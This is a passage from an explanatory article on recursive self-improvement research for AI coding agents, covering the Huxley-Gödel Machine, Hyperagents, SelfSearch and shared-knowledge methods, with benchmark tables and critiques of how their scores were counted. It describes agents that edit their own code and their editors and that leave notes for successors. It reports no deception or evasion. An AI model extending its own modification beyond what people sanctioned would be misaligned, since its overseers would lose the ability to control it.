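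In its simplest form, the estimate for an agent *a* is a pooled success rate:

M(a) = S(a)/(S(a) + F(a)),

where S(a) and F(a) are the numbers of tasks that the agents in *a*'s clade have solved and failed. In this example, every agent attempts 20 tasks and each parent has three children.

| | Parent's own score | Children's combined score | Score for the whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 of 20 (50%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
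| Agent B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 33 of 60 (55%) | 41 of 80 (51%) |

Agent A is the better coder, but agent B has the better record as an ancestor. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses Thompson sampling to decide which agent should have the next child. It draws a possible success rate for each clade from a *Beta distribution*, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a rate, and picks the agent with the highest draw. In the usual version, the distribution for a clade with S successes and F failures is Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), and agent B would have a higher draw than agent A about 98% of the time. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes unusually high, which gives untested agents a chance of being picked.

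A pooled rate penalises failed experiments. If one parent's three children solve 18, 3 and 3 of 20 tasks, and another parent's three children solve 9 each, the pooled rates are 40% and 45%. The second parent ranks higher, although someone who plans to use only the best agent would prefer the first, whose best child solves 90%.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports that the machine's designers prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine also evaluated a rewrite by everything that would follow it. The practical system can only use the results of existing descendants to estimate what future ones will do. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* reports that this system further improved coding performance.

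### The same first success with different futures

That paper also shows that a single success can be weak evidence of later ones. Its Proposition 22 describes two systems with the same language model, initial agent and four equally common tasks. In both, the initial agent proposes the same edit and produces the same successor, which proposes the same further edit.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Score |
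|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent, both systems | Fails | Fails | Fails | Solves | 25% |
| First successor, both systems | Solves | Fails | Fails | Solves | 50% |
| After the next edit, system X | Solves | Solves | Fails | Solves | 75% |
| After the next edit, system Y | Solves | Fails | Fails | Solves | 50% |

The systems differ only in how the model will behave with code that neither has run yet. In system X, the next edit leads to another improvement, while in system Y, neither that edit nor any later one changes the score.

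Testing the first successor more carefully would not help, because the results in the example are already exact. Generating more candidates at the first step would not help either, because every attempt produces the same edit. The paper proves that such a pair exists for any number of candidates and any number of later steps.

This limits what a test of one update can guarantee. The paper also gives a rule for accepting edits under which, with high probability, every accepted edit improves the expected score and the gains add up. The rule accepts an edit only if its gains on tasks the agent used to fail outweigh its possible losses on tasks the agent used to solve. It would correctly accept the first edit in both systems, but it cannot predict whether there will be another edit worth accepting.

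Scoring by descendants would eventually distinguish the two systems, but only after someone had built the next generation. One could then construct another pair that did not differ until one generation later.

The proposition does not establish how often this happens. It assumes new code can behave in any way, but in practice a better editing tool will often make the next edit easier. A lineage's record may therefore be good, though not conclusive, evidence about its future.

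### Passing on a way to improve

An agent that becomes better at writing poetry probably won't become better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides its program into a *task agent*, which does the work, and a *meta agent*, which can edit both the task agent and itself. The rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

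They ran each version of the system five times, for 100 rounds, on two jobs at once. The jobs were predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and designing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median score on new tasks.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Meta agent cannot change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
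| No archive of earlier agents | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full version did significantly better than the two restricted versions, but not significantly better than the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these tasks. Part of the early gain came from learning to format answers correctly. The initial agent scored zero on paper review because its output was in the wrong format, not because the underlying model could not judge papers.

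The researchers then tested whether the acquired skill at making improvements would transfer to a new task, grading solutions to very difficult mathematics problems. From each earlier run, they took the agent whose descendants had improved most over it, counting gains for less the more generations they took. If each generation multiplied a gain by 0.9, for example, a gain of 0.30 by the agent's child would count as 0.27, while a gain of 0.40 by a descendant five generations after the agent would count as only 0.24.

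For this test, they stopped the meta agent from changing and gave it 50 rounds to produce better task agents.

| What they transferred | Median gain in grading score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Only the task agent | 0.10 |
| Only the meta agent | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

The transferred agents and the initial agent all scored 0.0 on grading before these 50 rounds, but the transferred agents' descendants did far better than the initial agent's. This is stronger evidence that an agent's current score can be a poor guide to later improvement than the setbacks in the Darwin Gödel Machine's lineage were. However, the initial agent again failed because of its output format, so some of the difference may come from how well each meta agent could diagnose and fix that problem.

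The advantage almost disappeared in a longer test. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640, and runs that began with the initial agent reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. With five runs of each, the test could have missed a modest real advantage, but it gives little reason to think that the transferred skill led to better final agents. The skill seems mainly to have sped up early progress, and agents that began without it could catch up through their own learning.

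The meta agents had also started keeping notes. In one, an agent wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review but too harsh, while generation 64 was more balanced, and suggested combining their strengths. In a later note, an agent wrote that another change had gone too far and made the reviewer accept almost every paper. These notes gave the program's successors a stored memory that no one had designed, although people had set the goal it served.

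### Passing on records of earlier edits

The agents in *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) receive full records of earlier attempts at self-modification, including the reasoning, the commands and what went wrong. They see no benchmark tasks or scores while they edit themselves. The idea is that editing an agent already exercises skills that are useful for other tasks, such as finding faults in unfamiliar code.

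Yang and colleagues run two lineages of agents side by side for ten generations. They ask one to add useful abilities and the other to get better at changing course when a plan fails. Each agent edits a copy of itself, which becomes the next agent in its lineage, and agents in either lineage can read the latest records from both. The researchers test the final agent of each lineage, without selecting between candidates along the way.

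The two final agents had a higher average score than the initial agent on all three benchmarks, with both families of language models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, the final GPT agents scored 55.1% and 44.9%, up from the initial agent's 43.8%, and the final DeepSeek agents scored 73.0% and 71.9%, up from 65.2%. However, one DeepSeek agent's score fell from 68.3% to 66.7% on a benchmark covering several programming languages.

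SelfSearch achieved scores similar to those of methods that test each candidate, and its search cost less. With the DeepSeek models, producing both lineages cost $4.03, compared with $7.90 and $8.59 for the two competing methods.

Yang and colleagues measured the value of the records by running one version without them. In another version, the initial agent made every edit, so improvements to an agent's editing skills could not help with later edits. The table shows average success on 120 SWE-bench tasks.

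| Version | GPT models | DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| No records of earlier edits | 74.2% | 83.8% |
| Initial agent makes every edit | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| Full SelfSearch | 76.2% | 86.7% |

The full method did best with both model families, but by small margins. Its two GPT agents together solved five more tasks, out of 240 attempts, than the two without records, and with DeepSeek the difference was seven. Each figure comes from a single search, and Yang and colleagues say further work should check how consistent the gains are.

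The agents' code shows more clearly how the records helped. In generation 6, one GPT lineage built a tool for searching text and the other built a reader for the long records. By generation 7, each had read about the other's tool and copied it. The final agents used the search tool in ordinary tasks but never used the record reader there. The record reader was useful only for improving later agents, so a rule that scored each agent by its own tasks would have given it no direct credit.

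People still decided what these lineages should pursue. The researchers told the GPT agents to produce an agent better at improving agents, including itself, so an agent that built a tool for its successors was following instructions. The researchers refined those instructions by watching trial searches.

### Passing on shared knowledge

In *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (Wang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), only the agents' shared notes change from one generation to the next. Each agent starts fresh, reads some of these notes, attempts one task, contributes what it learned and disappears.

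An agent first posts claims about its own task, such as which checks were useful or which approach failed, and other agents can support or dispute them with evidence. The agents then discuss which claims also hold for other tasks. Finally, a language model condenses the discussion into short notes, with instructions to leave out advice without conditions for when it applies. Under that rule, the note that the replacement rover read, "new path: no samples", could have also mentioned the dust storm.

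The researchers tested the method on four sets of 50 tasks, running it for ten generations with Claude Haiku 4.5. For comparison, they ran the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents with the same model.

| Tasks | Shared knowledge | Hyperagents | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 86.7% | 70% | Not tested |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles) | 82.7% | 60% | Not tested |
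| Polyglot | 68.0% | 52% | 58% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 64.0% | 42% | 54% |

The shared-knowledge method also cost less in every case. On SWE-bench Pro, it cost $208, compared with $431 for hyperagents and $713 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The shared-knowledge figures are averages of three runs, while each of the other figures comes from a single run.

These scores probably overstate the value of the notes. Tasks left the pool once an agent solved them, so the percentages appear to count every task solved at any point in the ten generations. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each try would succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time, even if it learned nothing. Some of the notes were also about the same task the next agent was about to attempt.

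A further test avoids both problems. The researchers froze the notes after the tenth generation and gave them to agents facing 20 new tasks, chosen because both Haiku and another model, GPT-5.4-mini, had failed them in an earlier trial. A separate step turned the notes into a short memo for each task. The agents then worked without further discussion.

| Tasks and model | No notes | Notes by GPT-5.4-mini | Notes by Haiku |
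|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, GPT-5.4-mini | 8.3% | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| Polyglot, Haiku | 3.3% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.4-mini | 23.3% | 43.3% | 38.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1, Haiku | 13.3% | 28.3% | 23.3% |

The notes helped in every combination, though with 20 tasks the average gains were only about one or two extra solutions on Polyglot and two to four on ARC-AGI-1. Haiku did at least as well with GPT-5.4-mini's notes as with its own, so a successor can benefit from the notes of a predecessor with a different design.
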